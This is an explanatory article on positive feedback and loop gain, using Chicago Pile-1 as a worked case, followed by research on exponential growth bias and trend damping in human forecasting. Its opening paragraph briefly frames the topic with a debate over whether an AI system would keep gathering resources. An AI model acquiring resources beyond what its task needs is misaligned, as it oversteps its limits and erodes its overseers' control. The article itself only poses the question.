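# Why people expect growth to limit itself and underestimate runaway feedback

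## What is positive feedback, and when does it run away?

Positive feedback is a loop in which a change in a quantity causes further change in the same direction, as in an epidemic or a nuclear chain reaction. Negative feedback opposes the change, which is how the body keeps its temperature roughly constant. Psychologists have found that people tend to underestimate quantities that compound, a tendency called exponential growth bias, and that people often expect a steep rise to flatten by itself. Whether it does depends on how the process works. The answer matters to savers and epidemiologists, and it matters in two disputes about advanced artificial intelligence (AI): whether an AI system would stop gathering resources once it had enough, and whether AI that improves AI would speed up or stall.

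A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker is an everyday example of positive feedback. The microphone picks up a faint sound, the amplifier strengthens it, and the loudspeaker sends it back to the microphone, so a howl can build up from almost nothing. A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating on when the room cools below the setting and off when the room has warmed up. "Positive" means that the returning change is in the same direction as the original one, not that the result is good. For that reason, some modellers prefer the terms "reinforcing" and "balancing". Martinez-Moyano (2026), in *Modeling the dynamics of complex systems*, uses both pairs of terms and adds that real systems usually contain several loops at once. Their behaviour changes as different loops become dominant.

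### Loop gain and its threshold

With the volume turned down, a handclap near the microphone rings for a moment and dies away instead of building to a howl, even though the feedback is still positive. Lowering the volume reduces the loop gain, which is the size of the change that returns after one trip round the loop, divided by the size of the change that started it.

Suppose a push of 1 enters a loop whose gain is 0.5. After one trip 0.5 comes back, after the next 0.25, then 0.125, and so on. The total of all these contributions approaches 2 and never passes it. With a gain of 0.9 the returns shrink more slowly, and the total approaches 10. For any gain *g* between 0 and 1,

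1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g).

The total climbs steeply near the end of that range, from 20 at a gain of 0.95 to 100 at a gain of 0.99. At a gain of exactly 1, every trip returns as much as the one before, so the total rises by 1 each round forever. At a gain of 1.1, each return is larger than the last. The fiftieth is about 117, and the total grows without limit.

Positive feedback runs away only when the gain is above 1. Below that, it amplifies a push and then settles. Gains just below and just above 1 can look similar at first. After ten rounds, a push of 1 has grown to a total of about 10.5 with a gain of 0.99 and about 11.6 with a gain of 1.01, but the first total will level off at 100 while the second will grow without limit. The same formula covers negative feedback, where the gain is negative. A gain of −0.5 turns a push of 1 into 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − …, which adds up to two thirds.

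The climate offers a case of positive feedback on the safe side of the threshold. Warming makes land and sea release greenhouse gases, and these cause more warming. *Past rapid warmings as a constraint on greenhouse-gas climate feedbacks* uses abrupt warmings in the last ice age to estimate the size of the effect. Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide would amplify the eventual warming by about 15, 11 and 10 per cent respectively, and by about 46 per cent together. The combined figure is larger than the sum of the three because it is the gains that add up. They come to a little over 0.3, and 1/(1 − g) turns that into nearly one and a half times the original warming. These three loops make warming worse, and on their own they fall well short of making it run away. They do leave less room for any further loop, since each addition to the gain counts for more as the total nears 1. (Climate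 papers do not all use the word "gain" in this sense. In *Quantifying climate feedbacks in polar regions* it means the total amplification, 1/(1 − g), and the quantities that add up have the name "feedback factors".)

### Chicago Pile-1

A nuclear chain reaction has a loop gain that physicists can measure. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The rest escape through the surface or are absorbed by other materials. The Nuclear Museum defines the multiplication factor, *k*, as the average number of neutrons from fission that will cause another reaction. According to Université Paris-Saclay's *The Chicago piles* (2026), the neutron population collapses when *k* is below 1, holds steady when it equals 1, and grows when it is above 1, which physicists call divergence.

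Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, at the University of Chicago in the autumn of 1942. They stacked graphite bricks with lumps of uranium set into them. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so *k* rose with each layer.

To avoid crossing the threshold by accident, the builders left a piece of indium foil near the centre each night and measured in the morning how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, gives the readings in counts per minute as 42 at the 15th layer, 470 at the 36th, 4,400 at the 51st and 12,400 at the 54th. The reading rose by about 430 over the 21 layers after the 15th, but by 8,000 over the three layers after the 51st. The readings illustrate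 the formula 1/(1 − g). Uranium spontaneously emits a few neutrons, which supplied a small constant push, and the total response to that push grew towards infinity as the gain approached 1.

It is hard to predict where a curve that bends upwards so sharply will go vertical, so Fermi instead plotted the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the foil reading. This ratio would stay constant as the pile grew if the lattice could reach *k* = 1 only at infinite size, but in a better lattice it would fall, reaching zero at the threshold. It fell from 390 at the 15th layer to 9.5 at the 54th, on a line that met zero at about the 56th. The builders stopped at the 57th. Estimates made before construction had been much less accurate. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, the pile reached its critical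 size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for.

On 2 December 1942 the team drew out the cadmium strips, which had held the reaction down by absorbing neutrons. With all of them out, *k* was about 1.0006. The same lattices would have had factors between 1.03 and 1.07 at infinite size, so leakage and other losses took away nearly the whole surplus. The remaining six extra neutrons per ten thousand in each generation were enough to make the reaction grow. Fermi later recalled, in a passage the Nuclear Museum reproduces, that the intensity rose "at a slow but ever-increasing rate".

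At a gain of 1.0006, a neutron population needs about 1,155 generations to double. Fermi observed a doubling roughly every minute, so each generation took an average of about a twentieth of a second. Most neutrons from fission appear almost at once, but a small percentage appear late, and with *k* so close to 1 these delayed neutrons determine how fast the population grows. When the last cadmium rod was only a centimetre from the critical position, the reaction took hours to respond. The gain determines whether a process grows, but its speed also depends on the time per trip around the feedback loop.

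The reaction ended because of a neutron absorber that people had installed beforehand, not because of anything in the loop. *The Curve is Exponential*, a narrative account of the day, describes 28 minutes in which the recorder pen showed no levelling off. In Fermi's own report, the automatic safety device then pulled the safety rods into the pile, but in the US Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, Fermi ordered the emergency rod back in at 3:53 p.m. The pile was producing about half a watt by then and had no cooling system. At one doubling a minute, its power would have reached about 500 watts after ten more minutes and about 500 kilowatts after twenty, provided heat did not change the pile's properties.

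The pile also had built-in negative feedback. Electric motors pushed an automatic control rod in when the intensity rose above the chosen level and pulled it out when the intensity fell below. Any single cadmium strip could bring *k* below 1, and there was ample time to insert one because the intensity took a minute to double.

A feedback loop just below the threshold can amplify strongly without running away. In April 1945 Werner Heisenberg's group tested B8, a pile of uranium cubes in heavy water. With uranium and heavy water in the core, the neutron population in the surrounding graphite and water was 6.7 times what it was with the core empty, but the reaction still could not sustain itself. Heisenberg wrote afterwards that the material had been "just insufficient" and that a little more uranium would probably have been enough. Park, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear archaeology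 reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment*, reproduced his measurement with a computer model of the pile and found a *k* of 0.94. The strong amplification had made the shortfall look small, but raising *k* from 0.94 to 1 would have taken about twice the uranium and 2.2 times the heavy water.

### How fast a growing quantity grows

Once a loop is above its threshold, the growth can still take different shapes. One equation covers many of them:

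dx/dt = a·x^p

Here *x* is the quantity, dx/dt is how fast it grows, *a* is a positive constant, and *p* is how strongly the growth speed depends on *x*. For a chain reaction, *p* is 1 and *a* is the surplus *k* − 1 divided by the average time per generation, so *a* changes from negative to positive at the threshold *k* = 1.

Dividing both sides by *x* gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^(p−1), and this is where the cases part:

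- If *p* is below 1, the percentage rate falls as the quantity rises. A round patch of mould that spreads only at its rim has *p* = ½, because its edge grows as the square root of its area. It keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If *p* equals 1, the percentage rate is constant and the growth is exponential: x = x₀·e^(at), where x₀ is the starting amount. Bacteria with plenty of food behave like this. The doubling time is always ln 2/a, or about 0.69/a.
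- If *p* is above 1, the percentage rate rises with the quantity and the growth is hyperbolic. With *p* = 2, twice the quantity grows four times as fast. The solution is x = x₀/(1 − a·x₀·t), which reaches infinity at the finite time t = 1/(a·x₀).

Starting from 1, with *a* also set to 1, the successive doublings take the following times.

| Value of p | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
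| ½ (slower than exponential) | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 1 (exponential) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 (hyperbolic) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

In the bottom row the times are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must stop applying by the date at which it gives an infinite value, but we can't tell from the formula what will replace it.

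Exponential growth can be slow, although people often use "exponential" to mean fast. Money earning one per cent interest a year grows exponentially but takes about seventy years to double. Hyperbolic growth can also look slow for a long time before its last few doublings.

### Growth with a ceiling

None of those three laws contains a brake. The standard equation that does is the logistic one, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst proposed in the nineteenth century for populations that run short of resources:

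dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K)

*K* is the ceiling, and *r* is the growth rate when *x* is far below *K*. While *x* is small, the bracket is nearly 1 and growth is almost exponential. As *x* approaches *K*, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The quantity grows fastest at half the ceiling, and after that its growth slows. The process is self-limiting because growth weakens its own cause, as when bacteria eat up the food that lets them divide.

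The next table compares two quantities that start at 1 and have the same early growth. The first doubles each step, and the second follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of one million.

| Step | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 31,700 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 511,900 |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | about 971,100 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 999,100 |

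At step 10 the two differ by 0.1 per cent, and at step 15 by about 3 per cent, which ordinary measurement error could hide. At step 20 one is twice the other, and by step 30 the ratio is more than a thousand. It is therefore seldom possible to tell from early data where a ceiling lies, or whether there is one.

The logistic equation also assumes that the brake responds immediately to the present level, but real brakes often respond late. Martinez-Moyano lists several sources of delay, including construction times, slow measurement, and the time institutions take to approve and coordinate a response. He writes that such delays, combined with capacity limits, can worsen overshoot and collapse.

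A delay in the brake can turn a smooth levelling-off into an overshoot and collapse. In a step-by-step version of the same process, the quantity grows each step by a fraction 1 − x/K of itself, where K is the ceiling of one million. If x is the present level, the quantity rises smoothly to the ceiling and stays there. If x is the level three steps earlier, the quantity passes the ceiling at step 21, reaches nearly 4.9 million at step 24, then drops to about 800,000 in one step and to nothing in the next. The ceiling and the strength of the brake are the same in both versions. Three steps are a long delay here because the quantity initially doubles about every step, but they would be trivial if doubling took a hundred steps.

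### Two errors that produce the same low forecast

A person can underestimate growth for either of two reasons, and the difference matters a good deal when interpreting the evidence about human judgement.

One error is misjudging how fast a running loop grows. Someone may accept that a quantity starting at 1 doubles every step with nothing in its way, and still guess that it will reach a few thousand by step 20, when the answer is over a million. Exponential growth bias is an error of this kind, and a calculator can correct it.

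The other mistake concerns the brake. Someone may do the doubling correctly and still expect the rise to stop at a few thousand, because things usually level off. If the process has no such brake, or has one that acts three steps late, the forecast will be wrong even if the arithmetic is right. To avoid this mistake, the person needs to know what feeds the loop, whether the growth uses it up, and how quickly anything that opposes the growth responds.

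Both people may write down the same number, so a low forecast alone does not show which mistake they made. An experimenter has to separate the two mistakes, for instance by telling people that growth will continue at a constant rate, or by asking where they think the ceiling is. People can also forecast too high. A forecaster who extends the exponential column to step 30 when the logistic one applies will be too high by a factor of a thousand, and one who sees amplification may assume a runaway when the gain is only 0.94. Expecting a brake is a factual claim about a system, and it can be true, as it was for Chicago Pile-1, where the safety rods hung ready outside the pile before anyone drew out the last strip of cadmium.

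## How badly do people underestimate growth that compounds?

When people extend an exponential series by intuition, they usually guess too low, often by more than half. The shortfall depends on how many steps ahead they have to look. Psychologists and economists have measured this exponential growth bias with invented statistics, pond weed, interest on savings and counts of coronavirus cases. Most of their tasks test whether people can judge how fast a feedback loop grows once it is running, and few test whether people expect something to stop it.

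### A pollution index and a pond

In the earliest known experiment, reported in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people a pollution index for each year from 1970 to 1974 and asked what it would be in 1979. The index rose about 2.72-fold each year, so the five values were roughly 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. At the same rate it would reach about 22,000 in 1979, which Wagenaar and Sagaria took as the correct answer. Nine in ten participants gave less than half that number. In their experiments, it was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct answer.

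Such figures partly reflect the length of the forecast. The year 1979 is five steps beyond the last value, and an error in the yearly factor compounds at every step. Someone who multiplied by 2.37 each year instead of 2.72 would be 13 per cent too low after one step, at half the correct value after five, and at a quarter after ten. But to finish below a tenth of the correct value after five steps, a person has to multiply by less than about 1.7 a year, which is a large error even over one step.

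To see whether people do better with a process they can picture than with an abstract index in a table, Wagenaar and Timmers (1979) ran three experiments on duckweed spreading over a pond, reported in *The pond-and-duckweed problem*. People underestimated the duckweed's growth too. A well-known riddle with the same setting illustrates the difficulty. If the weed doubles every day and covers the pond on day 30, it covers half the pond on day 29 and less than one per cent on day 23, when the water still looks clear. According to the survey of earlier work by Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, the bias also persists when researchers pay for correct estimates, and among people with mathematical training or experience of growth processes.

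Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people misperceive growth much less when it is shown as a falling series, in both numbers and graphs. Population growth, for example, can be shown as land per person, which falls, instead of people per square kilometre, which rises. About a quarter of the participants who worked with numbers met the statistical norm. People also differed more in their sensitivity to the rate of growth than in earlier experiments. Timmers and Wagenaar concluded that extending a rising series is so difficult that almost everyone does it badly, which hides these differences.

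### Multiplying by too little, or drawing too straight a line

Wagenaar and Sagaria described the error with a model that has two parameters. If the true growth factor per step is e^b, people multiply by

α·e^(βb)

instead. The parameter β is the share of the exponent that people take into account, and α is a correction that makes up for some of what they miss. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, put β at typically below 0.2 and α at 1 or a little above. For the pollution index, b is 1. With β at 0.2 and α at 1.1, people would multiply by 1.34 a year and arrive at about 650 for 1979, which is 3 per cent of the exponential answer.

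In this model, people correctly multiply by a constant factor at every step, but the factor they infer from the data is much too small. The psychologist Gregory Jones proposed instead that people continue the series as a polynomial, meaning a straight line or a curve built from the square, cube or some higher power of time. Any polynomial eventually falls behind exponential growth.

*Perception of inflation* (Jones, 1984) tested this account on results that Gideon Keren had published the year before. Keren had studied how the bias differs between cultures, and his participants included people in Israel, where prices were then rising very fast. He had analysed their answers with a version of the exponential model, but Jones argued that a polynomial model fitted better. Jones had earlier proposed that people use higher powers for steeper series. Being free to choose the power makes a good fit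 easier to get, so the account needs a test that specifies in advance which power people will use.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart from a single forecast. The table shows what several methods give for the pollution index.

| How someone continues 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | Answer for 1979 |
|---|---|
| Multiplying by 2.72 each year | about 22,000 |
| Fourth-power polynomial through all five values | 4,353 |
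| Quadratic curve through the last three values | 1,483 |
| Multiplying by 1.34 each year | about 650 |
| Straight line through the last two values | 613 |

A person who multiplies by 1.34 every year would forecast about 2,800 for 1984, and a person who adds 93 every year would forecast about 1,078. Their forecasts for a nearer year would be only about 6 per cent apart, so an experimenter who wants to know which method people use has to ask for distant forecasts, or for several forecasts from the same person.

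If people fitted the most flexible polynomial the data allowed, their forecasts should improve with more data, rising from 1,483 with three values to 4,353 with five. Wagenaar and Timmers found no improvement from extra data points, which is evidence against people fitting ever more flexible curves. People may still draw a straight line or a simple curve however much data they have.

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots. They varied the noise in the data, the scale of the vertical axis, and whether participants pointed to their answer or gave a number. Participants extended the linear trends precisely and with little bias, so exponential growth bias can't be a general inability to extend trends.

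### The case against the pollution study

Researchers had cited Wagenaar and Sagaria's paper at least 320 times by January 2022, and the pandemic had sharply increased the citation rate. Hamann (2022) reviewed the paper in *On getting it right by being wrong* and called it "seriously flawed". He presents the case as a reminder that experienced researchers also underestimate exponential dynamics, and does not claim that people judge growth well. He urges researchers to check famous results before citing them, so that they don't repeat errors for decades.

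Whether or not Hamann's verdict is right, the study's standard of correctness is shaky, because five values do not determine the tenth. The fourth-power polynomial in the table fits all five index values exactly, yet its answer for 1979 is less than a fifth of the one that Wagenaar and Sagaria counted as correct. A participant who gave that answer would be among the nine in ten who underestimated badly.

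Rounding adds to the difficulty. The step from 3 to 7 implies a yearly growth factor of 2.33, while the step from 55 to 148 implies 2.69. Someone who compounded the first factor correctly would reach about 10,200, still less than half of 22,000.

Participants might also give a low answer because the question is about pollution. An increase from 148 to 22,000 is about 150-fold in five years, and a participant could reasonably expect a government to act, or factories to run out of fuel, long before then. Their answer would look the same as one from someone who failed to compound the growth.

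The nine-in-ten figure is therefore not a reliable measure of how badly people perceive growth. But the evidence for the bias does not depend on that figure, since people also underestimate growth when the question states the growth rate and has only one correct answer. The best-studied questions of this type are about money.

### Loans and savings

Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009), in *Exponential growth bias and household finance*, defined the bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". Other researchers have adopted this definition, including Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*.

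People who expect savings to grow by the same amount each year forget that interest earns interest. A deposit of $1,000 at 7 per cent a year earns $70 in the first year. Someone who adds $70 for every further year expects $1,350 after five years, slightly less than the true balance of $1,403. After thirty years they expect $3,100, but the account holds $7,612.

People can misjudge the interest on loans in a related way. Suppose a shop lends a customer $1,000 for furniture and asks for twelve monthly payments of $100. The customer pays $200 in interest on $1,000, which looks like 20 per cent. But the debt shrinks with every payment, so the customer owes on average only a little more than half of the $1,000 over the year, and the true annual rate is about 35 per cent. Stango and Zinman traced people's underestimates of both future savings and loan interest rates to the same tendency.

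Stango and Zinman also found that households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households. A bias that leads people to underestimate the cost of debt and the reward for saving would produce this correlation, but so might a trait they did not measure, such as a lack of interest in money matters.

Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, measured the bias in a representative sample of Americans whom they paid for accurate answers. They classed about a third as fully biased, which means answering as if interest did not compound. People with a stronger bias had accumulated fewer assets.

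Levy and Tasoff also worked out mathematically how such a person would behave over a lifetime. Under certain conditions, the person spends too much early on. They also keep changing their plans because the balance keeps surprising them. A saver finds more in the account than expected and plans to spend more, while a borrower finds a larger debt than expected and has to cut back. Such a person can be perfectly patient and still have to revise the plan every year, whereas economists often attribute broken financial plans to a preference for immediate pleasure that people later regret.

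In a later experiment, *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (2017), Levy and Tasoff found that people overrate their own answers to these calculations, so they may not think to use a calculator or ask an adviser. Some participants were also offered a spreadsheet, and they were willing to pay $4.59 for it on average, though it did not improve their performance. Three quarters of the people in the spreadsheet group significantly overestimated how well they would use it, and paying for it lowered their overall earnings.

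In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (2019), Cordes, Foltice and Langer offered participants help with the arithmetic on tasks of varying complexity. The amount participants would pay for this help was barely related to how much it would benefit them. Errors can come from the arithmetic or from misunderstanding how compounding works, and help with arithmetic does little for someone who has set up the wrong calculation. Cordes and colleagues concluded that participants did not really understand how these two problems combined in their own errors.

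### Coronavirus cases in March 2020

In the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, psychologists could study an exponential process that many people were following in the news. In the second half of March 2020, Lammers and colleagues surveyed Americans recruited through an online platform for paid tasks. In Study 1, participants estimated from memory the total number of US cases on each of the five days from Tuesday 17 March to Saturday 21 March.

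The average guesses rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and participants underestimated the growth over the whole period by 45.7 per cent. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. Their guesses of the number of cases were higher than those of liberals for the first three days, but rose more slowly over the whole period.

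The straightness of the guesses is weak evidence by itself, because even perfect answers would look nearly straight over five days of exponential growth. If cases double every three days, a straight line accounts for about 98 per cent of the variation among five daily totals. Comparing the guesses with the real counts is more informative, because guesses that are too high early and too low late mean that people missed part of the rise.

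Memory could produce some of the same pattern. A participant who had only a vague idea of the week's figures might give similar numbers for every day, which would be too high at the start and too low at the end. Study 1 therefore measures a mixture of how people perceive growth and how closely they had followed the news. Its advantage over a forecast is that the growth had already happened, so low figures for Saturday could not have come from expecting the epidemic to slow down later.

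Underestimating growth also leads people to underestimate the benefit of slowing it. If 1,000 cases double every three days, there are about a million after thirty days, but if they double every six days, there are only 32,000. Halving the growth rate therefore prevents about 97 per cent of the cases, while someone who assumes linear growth would expect it to prevent about half of the new ones. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports an experiment in which people drastically underestimated this benefit when they were given daily growth rates and asked to judge numbers of cases.

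Schonger and Sele also asked participants how they thought other people would answer. In the two conditions where the question was about numbers of cases, 83 and 91 per cent believed that others would underestimate them. They were right, but they underestimated the growth themselves too. Knowing about the bias evidently isn't enough to correct for it. This fits the overconfidence that Levy and Tasoff found, since a person can believe that most people get such questions wrong and still trust their own answer.

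We do not yet have a good average figure for how much people underestimate the spread of infectious diseases. Berg and colleagues searched five databases for studies of how people perceive exponential growth in epidemics. From 365 distinct results, they read 50 articles in full, and by February 2022 they had found eleven experiments and one survey that met their criteria. The studies' methods and measures varied so much that they did not combine the results statistically.

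### When the question supplies the growth law

*Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) formally defines an accurate belief. If an exponential function f(t) gives the true amount at time *t*, and b(t) is the amount a person believes there to be, the belief is completely accurate when b(t) = f(t) at every time *t*. In such a task the function is fixed, and the person cannot affect whether the growth continues.

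This standard is sensible for a savings account with a fixed rate or for last week's case numbers. A wrong answer in these cases must come from an error in perception, memory or calculation. It can't show that the person believes growth usually stops by itself, because the question leaves no possibility that the growth stops.

Forecasts about real events are harder to interpret, even when the experimenter states the growth rate. In Study 3, Lammers and colleagues told participants the current number of US cases and that it doubled every three days, then asked them to estimate the number fifteen days later. Five doublings multiply the starting number by 32. Participants could give a lower answer because they had miscalculated or because they thought closing schools and offices would slow the virus. Miscalculation must have played a part, because estimates rose when participants worked through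 the period three days at a time. But the study could not show how much of the remaining shortfall came from beliefs about the epidemic. To measure such beliefs, including trend damping (the tendency to forecast a flatter trend than the data imply), psychologists have to leave the future course of the process open.

Schonger and Sele point out that most exponential processes have a ceiling, and that a logistic curve may describe the long run better. In a common classroom example, bacteria double every twenty minutes. After two days, a single cell would have 2¹⁴⁴ descendants, which at a trillionth of a gram each would weigh several thousand times as much as the Earth. A participant who gave a far smaller number would fail the test, but that number would be closer to what happens in a real flask.

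## Why do people expect a steep trend to flatten?

If a company's sales have risen by 10 units a month for four years and a forecaster predicts that they will now rise by 8, the forecaster has damped the trend. People who extend a graph by eye often do this. Their forecasts fall below a rising trend line and above a falling one, and the gap widens the further ahead they forecast. The graph doesn't show how sales will grow in future, so a low forecast may reflect a belief that growth will slow.

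People forecast too little change for straight-line trends as well as curves, which sets trend damping apart from exponential growth bias. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers divided the task into two stages. A person first notices the properties of a series, such as whether it is accelerating, and then uses them to produce further values. Someone who overlooks the acceleration of an exponential series will forecast too low even if they don't expect growth to slow. A straight line has no acceleration to overlook, so people must damp it for another reason.

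*Intuitive time-series extrapolation* (Eggleton, 1982) found that people damp trends more when the data are noisy, with points scattered widely around the trend. *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals* (Lawrence and Makridakis, 1989) gave 350 business students 18 series that differed in trend, noise and graphical presentation. The students' forecasts differed from simple regression, which extends the best-fitting straight line, in how they responded to trend and presentation, but not in how they responded to noise. Lawrence and Makridakis wrote that damping "appears to reflect a good deal of common sense".

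### Three explanations

In *Trend Damping* (2013), the psychologists Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers tested three explanations for why people damp trends.

One explanation is that people adjust too little. They start from the last data point, move away from it in the direction of the trend, and stop too soon. If the true slope is *s*, their forecasts have slope c·s, where *c* is less than 1, so every trend comes out too flat, whether steep or shallow.

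Another possibility is that forecasts drift towards the average trend in the experiment. The slope of the forecasts would then be

w·s + (1 − w)·m

where *m* is the average slope of all the graphs the person has seen in the session, and *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to the graph in front of them. This is a sensible way to handle noisy data, because an uncertain estimate improves when it borrows from similar cases. But it would make damping largely a product of how researchers had designed their studies. Many earlier experiments mixed rising and falling series, whose average is close to flat.

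Harvey and Reimers also proposed that people have adapted to the world outside the laboratory. The same formula applies, but *m* now includes the trends a person has seen there. Growth in nature and business often slows as resources run out, as in a logistic curve, and statisticians have improved their forecasts of real time series by damping the trends. People who have learned from experience that growth slows would damp steep trends too.

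The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for shallow trends. If people adjust too little, they will forecast too little growth for these as well. If their forecasts shift towards a typical slope, they will forecast too much growth whenever the trend is shallower than that. Harvey and Reimers called this error anti-damping, and nobody had yet demonstrated it.

### Twenty graphs per person

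In Experiment 1, online volunteers acted as advisers to a company. Each participant saw 20 graphs of sales over 50 periods and clicked on the screen to forecast the next eight. After forecasting for each graph, they saw the actual values and a score. Harvey and Reimers received 793 sets of data and analysed 662, excluding those from people who had taken part before or had made extreme forecasts.

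All the curves rose to the same height at period 50, but some were slowing by then and others were accelerating. Over the next eight periods, the curve that slowed most would rise by 9 pixels, a straight line by 48, and the curve that accelerated most by 119. Participants forecast too little growth for most of the accelerating curves and too much (anti-damping) for the two slowing ones. Both errors were generally larger when the data were noisier.

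People's forecasts also depended on the other graphs they saw in the session. One group saw mainly slowing curves and straight lines, while another saw only accelerating curves. Both sets included the same two accelerating curves, and the group that saw the shallower set gave lower forecasts for them.

Experiment 2 used straight lines. Harvey and Reimers paid the participants, with bonuses for accuracy, in case those in Experiment 1 had not tried hard enough. They recruited 299 people in Britain and analysed the forecasts of 243. One group saw five shallow lines and the other saw five steep ones. Two lines appeared in both sets. The table gives the average slope of people's forecasts, in pixels per period.

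| Slope of the line shown | Shallow set, little noise | Shallow set, more noise | Steep set, little noise | Steep set, more noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.20 | – | – |
| 1.4 | 1.77 | 1.87 | – | – |
| 2.2 | 2.32 | 2.28 | – | – |
| 3.0 | 2.80 | 2.78 | 3.03 | 3.51 |
| 3.8 | 3.34 | 3.15 | 3.68 | 3.90 |
| 4.6 | – | – | 4.15 | 4.39 |
| 5.4 | – | – | 4.95 | 4.53 |
| 6.2 | – | – | 5.42 | 4.89 |

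People made the shallowest lines too steep and the steepest lines too shallow. They also forecast more growth for the same line when the rest of the set was steeper. With little noise, the figures fit the formula with a *w* of about 0.75 in both sets. With more noise, *w* falls to about 0.6 in the shallow set and 0.4 in the steep set, so people relied less on the line in front of them when it was harder to see.

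The middle line of each set has a slope equal to the set's average, so drift towards that average would leave forecasts for it unbiased. In the steep set, however, people gave the middle line a slope of 4.15 instead of 4.6 when there was little noise. Too little adjustment could explain this shortfall, but it should also have led people to flatten the middle line of the shallow set, and they made it slightly steeper, at 2.32 instead of 2.2. A pull towards some familiar slope of two or three pixels per period, added to the pull of the other graphs, would explain both results.

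After each graph, participants in these two experiments saw that the trend had continued, so they had evidence that trends in this task did not fade. Their average forecasts over the 20 graphs still damped the steep trends.

### One graph per person

In Experiment 3, each participant made forecasts for only one series, without feedback, so the forecasts could not drift towards other trends in the session. The series was a slowing curve, a straight line or an accelerating curve. It rose or fell, had less or more noise, and was labelled as either profits or losses. Participants read that the trend was "based on real trends seen in business forecasting". Of the 1,265 people who made forecasts, Harvey and Reimers kept 965 in the main analysis.

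Participants damped the straight lines and the accelerating curves, forecasting less change than the trend implied. They did the opposite for the slowing curves, though more weakly. Harvey and Reimers concluded that neither adjusting too little for the trend nor the mix of graphs in a session could explain the whole pattern, and that people have adapted to the trends in their environment.

The damping of straight lines and accelerating curves is secure, since it remained when Harvey and Reimers put every excluded participant back. The evidence for anti-damping is much weaker. Among all 450 people who saw a slowing curve, the effect was not significant. Removing only the most extreme forecasts left 406 people and a p-value of 0.12, which means that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about one time in eight. A stricter rule left 386 people and a p-value of 0.048, and the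 rule in the main analysis left 339 and a p-value of 0.006. Some exclusions are reasonable, because online participants sometimes click at random. But a result that becomes significant only after enough people are removed is weak evidence against the idea that people adjust too little.

Anti-damping of a slowing curve may also have a simpler cause, which is that people extend the curve in a straight line. Harvey and Reimers found little sign that participants, as a group, drew curved forecasts. If someone starts at the last point of the slowing curve and continues at the average slope of the previous 25 periods, their forecast will be about 3 pixels too high after eight periods. On the accelerating curve, the same method gives a forecast about 13 pixels too low. Neither error requires any belief about how growth behaves in the world. However, the method gives the right answer for a straight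 line, so it cannot explain why people damped straight lines.

In *Bars, lines and points* (2022), Reimers and Harvey again gave each person one series. The first two experiments, with 1,639 people in the analysis, included a slowing curve and a straight line with a slope of 3 pixels per period. Reimers and Harvey reported damping in all conditions. This does not refute the adaptation account, because the curve slowed less sharply than the one from 2013, and a slope of 3 is close to the point where damping had changed to anti-damping. But the later experiments did not reproduce the anti-damping, and neither paper tested a single straight line with a slope well below 3. Such a line would be a better test than a curve, because a person who merely extended it would make no error.

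Some results suggest that forecasts depend on how people produce them as well as on what people expect. In *Adaptive Anchoring Model*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2017) showed 1,620 people a series of monthly earnings, either all at once or one month at a time. People who saw the months one by one predicted the next value better. Kusev and colleagues explain this as a version of anchoring in which people who see the whole series at once start from something close to its average, while those who see it month by month start from the latest value. Both groups presumably had similar experience of growth outside the experiment, so adaptation to that experience would not by itself explain the difference.

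Harvey continued to use the older explanation for part of the process. *Order effects in judgmental forecasting* (Theocharis and Harvey, 2015) describes people as starting from the last data point and usually adjusting too little. This is compatible with adaptation, because experience might determine roughly how steep a forecast people consider plausible, while the starting point determines how far they move towards it.

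### Inflation, culture and winning streaks

If people have learned to expect flattening, their forecasts should be worst where growth is steepest compared with what they are used to. In the formula, the shortfall is (1 − *w*)·(*s* − *m*). With a *w* of 0.75 and a familiar slope *m* of 3, a person would underestimate a slope *s* of 6 by 0.75 and a slope of 12 by 2.25, three times as much. People used to faster growth would have a higher *m* and make smaller errors.

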